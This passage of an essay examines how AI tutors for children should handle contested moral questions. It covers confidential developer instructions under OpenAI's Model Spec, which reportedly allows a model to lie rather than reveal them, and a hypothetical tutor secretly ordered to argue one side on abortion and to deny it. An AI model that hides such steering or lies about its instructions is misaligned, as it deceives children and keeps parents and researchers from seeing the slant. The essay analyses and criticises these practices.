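Hess and McAvoy's students were also older than 12, had classmates who might disagree aloud, and knew their teachers. A pupil who knows that her teacher grew up on a dairy farm can take that into account when he defends eating meat, but she has no comparable way to put an AI tutor's opinion in context.

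### When a tutor says "I think"

A tutor's opinion comes from its training and instructions. The tutor has never decided whether to give up meat, so it can't set the example that made Kelly value disclosure. It could try Kelly's safeguards, but models tend to agree with their users. A tutor that invites criticism of its view may abandon that view at the child's first objection, which would teach her very little about how to hold a conviction.

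Children may well hear such opinions. Constantin reports that OpenAI's October 2026 rules let the model take a side when someone asks it to. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI wanted the model, if pressed to choose a side, to remind users that its reply doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's views. A child who hears this might reasonably wonder whose view it is. If the developer had ordered the opinion, the reminder would also mislead her.

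*Generative AI* (2026), a set of safety standards from England's Department for Education for products used in schools, asks developers to avoid statements such as "I think", except in short, clearly marked role play. The department prefers phrases like "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data", mainly to stop children from treating a product as a person and becoming attached to it.

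Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, doubt that rules about wording address this concern. They discuss two recent studies of adults. In one, a chatbot seemed just as humanlike and trustworthy whether it used "I" or "The system", although adding a voice made it seem more human. In the other, a more expressive voice did not lead to worse wellbeing than text. How much people used the chatbot and how they perceived it mattered more.

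Children might respond differently from adults. Neither result shows what a child takes "I think" to mean in a moral answer. Even if the phrase doesn't make a chatbot seem more humanlike to her, she could still assume that it had considered the question and reached a conclusion.

Banning "I think" could make things worse on moral questions. Removing those words from "I think eating meat is wrong" makes an opinion sound like a fact. "This system generates the answer that eating meat is wrong" is accurate, but a child may take it for the result of a calculation.

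A better reply would name the people responsible: "The company that made this tutor wants it to argue against eating meat. Lots of people disagree with the company." If nobody chose the slant, the company could tell parents what its tests found, for instance that the tutor favoured vegetarianism in six of every ten replies. That would be more informative than having the tutor say what it believes. When the tutor answers the question about the classmate, it doesn't need "I think" because it can explain that shutting her out hurts her.

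### Confidential instructions

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should keep the text of developer instructions private by default. It can usually share some facts, such as its model family and the tools it can use. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service agent who uses a training manual to answer customers' questions but doesn't show it to them.

OpenAI also limits this secrecy. If instructions materially change an answer, the model must not apply them quietly in a way that would mislead the user. In one example, the developer allows only metric units and the user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. The model also shouldn't lie to protect instructions it only assumes are confidential.

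When a developer explicitly marks an instruction as confidential, the ban on quietly misleading the user no longer applies. The model should still refuse to answer rather than lie if it can, but OpenAI would rather it lie outright than reveal the confidential text. OpenAI expects such cases to be very rare and to arise mostly when somebody is trying to trick the model.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A tutor's instructions may contain test answers, or details that would help a child get around a safety filter, and a firm may not want competitors to copy its work. None of these reasons justifies hiding an instruction to take a side on abortion.

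The October 2026 edition may word the rule differently. But Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, so developers can probably customise a tutor much as before.

### A tutor with a secret instruction

Suppose a company that runs an AI tutor gives it this instruction: "If a pupil asks about abortion, explain why it is wrong. Leave out other views. This instruction is confidential." A 12-year-old asks the tutor whether abortion is wrong and gets a clear, well-written case against it.

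If the instruction lacked its last sentence, OpenAI's rule on misleading users would seem to require some warning, because the instruction changed the whole answer. But OpenAI approves a one-sided reply with no warning in its affirmative action example, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. Unlike someone who asks for miles and gets kilometres, the girl can't see that the tutor left out an argument.

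The student might get suspicious and ask, "Did someone tell you what to say about abortion?" Because the instruction is confidential, the model should refuse to answer, and give the same refusal if no such instruction exists. OpenAI's sample wording is "Sorry, I can't help with that." An adult might find this odd and look elsewhere, but a 12-year-old would probably drop the question.

OpenAI forbids the model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", including by emphasising points selectively or omitting viewpoints. But the agenda here belongs to the tutor company, so the rule doesn't clearly apply, even though the girl would see no difference between the two kinds of steering.

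OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. If a user wants a different factual stance, putting it in an instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible". This works when the user writes the instruction, but if a developer writes it and hides it, only the developer can see the change.

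OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It has also pointed out that users can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products. This is little help to a child who is too young for a ChatGPT account and has to use the tutor her school chose. If the tutor company's deception broke OpenAI's usage policies, OpenAI could act against the company's account, but only after someone noticed the deception.

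The English standards protect her better, at least on paper. Under *Generative AI*, products should not deceive or mislead users, or express unjustified confidence. An English school could reject the tutor on these grounds. But the standards are guidance for products used in education, and they don't cover a general chatbot she uses at home.

A model maker could close most of the gap with one rule forbidding developers of children's products to keep confidential any instruction for the tutor to take a side on a contested moral question. Developers could still give such instructions, but the tutor would have to admit to them.

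### Publishing instructions, labelling values and explaining answers

A company could publish all its developer instructions except for test answers and safety details. Few parents would read them, but one journalist or parents' group could read them on behalf of thousands of families. Anthropic began publishing the instructions for its Claude app in 2024, so this is practical. However, a tutor with no instruction about abortion can still lean toward one side because of its training, and the published instructions wouldn't reveal that.

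Disclosing a tutor's behaviour rules gives parents part of the information they need. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith promise that Anthropic will be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended. They also say that Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and accept that this makes Claude less predictable and harder to evaluate. A parent who reads the constitution will learn what character Anthropic wants Claude to have, but she can't tell from it exactly what Claude would say to her daughter about eating meat.

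A label would be much easier to use. The English standards already ask for something similar, since developers should state a product's purpose, its subject and the ages it is for. "Mathematics, ages 11 to 14" tells a parent nothing about moral answers, though. A label that named the values taught might read:

"When adults disagree about a moral question, such as abortion or eating meat, this tutor explains the main views and doesn't choose between them. It teaches that cruelty, cheating and shutting people out because of their religion are wrong. Our company wrote these rules, and your school hasn't changed them. We last updated them on 1 September."

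Every company will want to call its tutor balanced, even if it isn't, so the label should link to test results, preferably from people who disagree with each other about the questions tested. The label should also change when a school or parent changes the settings. An openly one-sided tutor could have an honest label too, such as "This tutor teaches Catholic moral doctrine", and many parents would find that more useful than a vague promise of balance.

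The tutor could also explain itself when a child asks, "Why did you say that?" However, the model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. The company can avoid this by writing a short, accurate account of its rules, which the tutor can show the child. But this only helps children who think to ask, and those who most need the explanation may be the least likely to ask for it.

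The three methods suit different readers. Parents can use the label, and researchers can use the published instructions to check whether the label is true. A child is unlikely to look at either, so a tutor that takes a side on a contested question should say so in the reply itself. One or two sentences would be enough: "This tutor gives the Catholic Church's answer. Many people disagree, and you can ask for their reasons."

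### Who should see the conversations

Parents could find out what a tutor has told their child by reading the conversations, but OpenAI doesn't allow this for teenagers. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) notes that even the company's safety alerts give parents only limited information.

There is a case for giving parents more access, because they may have no other way to learn that a tutor has spent months arguing against their beliefs. In OpenAI's announcement of its rules for teenagers, Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, recommends that trusted adults thoroughly supervise young people's experiences with AI and discuss them. Parental access is easiest to defend for a nine-year-old, whose parents usually know what she reads and whom she visits.

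A teenager has more to lose if her parents can read her questions. She may want to ask whether it is wrong to be gay, or whether she has to believe in God, and she might not ask if they could see it. We lack studies that measure this effect directly for AI tutors, but there is related evidence from school monitoring software and from medicine.

In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 58% of high school students agreed that they don't share their true thoughts or ideas online because they know they are being monitored. Eight in ten said monitoring made them more careful about what they searched for. Some of this caution is presumably harmless or even useful, since schools install monitoring software partly to discourage searches for pornography and violence. The survey also relied on students' own accounts, which may differ from what they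 do.

In an experiment published in 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 California high school students listen to a recording of a visit to a doctor, who either promised confidentiality or didn't mention it. Without a promise, 39% said they would be willing to tell this doctor about matters such as sex, drugs and mental health. With a promise, about 47% did. The share who said they would go back to the doctor rose from 53% to 67%. Most students would have given the same answer either way, but the minority whose answer depended on the promise may include the teenagers with the most to hide.

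Reading a child's conversations may also be a poor way to get to know her. In a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, published in 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents' knowledge of their children's lives came mainly from what the children chose to tell them, and much less from questions and rules. The study was correlational, and children with little to hide may talk more. Still, a parent who reads a daughter's question about abortion without her permission risks making her less willing to confide in them.

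Parents can mostly find out what the tutor teaches without seeing what their child has asked it. A company could give parents their own login to a copy of the tutor with the same instructions and settings, and they could ask it about abortion, eating meat or anything else. The copy wouldn't show how the child's earlier conversations had affected the tutor's answers. The company could test for that by asking the same questions after different simulated conversations, and publish how much the answers changed.

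Schools have other reasons to keep records. Under the English standards, products should log prompts and replies, and alert staff to possible safeguarding problems. They should also report how much each pupil discusses personal matters, without directly disclosing what the pupil wrote. This is a sensible compromise, though staff could worry about a girl who asks many moral questions about her family only because she is curious.

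The same standards discourage products from prompting pupils to discuss personal or emotionally sensitive topics. A tutor that followed this strictly couldn't ask the 12-year-old whether her question about shutting out a classmate came from something that had happened. The rule protects children from intrusive questions, but here it could keep the tutor from learning that a girl has nobody to sit with.

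Whatever the policy is, the child should know it before she asks anything. One of OpenAI's four commitments to teenagers is to set clear expectations, and the English standards point to existing guidance that a company monitoring children should clearly tell them so. A tutor could open with a message such as "Your teachers can read what you write here. Your parents can't, but an adult may contact them if you seem to be in danger." The child should also be able to read her own past conversations. If the tutor told her in March that eating meat was wrong and in June that it was fine, she could see the change and ask why.

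### Hidden steering and open advocacy

Suppose a company is determined to have its tutor turn children against abortion. The tutor could argue against abortion openly, or it could appear balanced while leaving out the best arguments on the other side.

Hidden steering seems clearly worse than open steering. A child who knows that the tutor is arguing for one side can look for the other side, ask her parents or decide to ignore the tutor. If she believes the answer is balanced, she has no reason to do any of this, so the company has partly kept her from assessing the reasons, which is close to the definition of indoctrination. Her parents also can't object to a slant they don't know about, and researchers may take years to find it.

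However, an openly stated view may influence a child more than a hidden slant. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation moved adults much further than weeks of occasional hidden arguments. A child who has relied on a tutor for years may take "abortion is wrong" as the answer and stop thinking about the question, while a subtle slant might not affect her. Telling her where the view comes from may not reduce its influence much, since adults in the trolley experiments followed moral advice about as readily when they knew it came from a chatbot.

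Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advisers give more biased advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company that discloses its tutor's moral views might similarly feel entitled to push those views harder.

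This reply shows that open advocacy can still do harm, but it doesn't justify hiding the advocacy. A company can avoid both dangers by not having its tutor take sides on questions such as abortion. If it sells a tutor that does take sides, because parents or a religious school want one, it should disclose the slant and have the tutor give the child the strongest opposing arguments. She needs those arguments to judge whether the tutor's answer is right, because a warning only tells her that it is one-sided.
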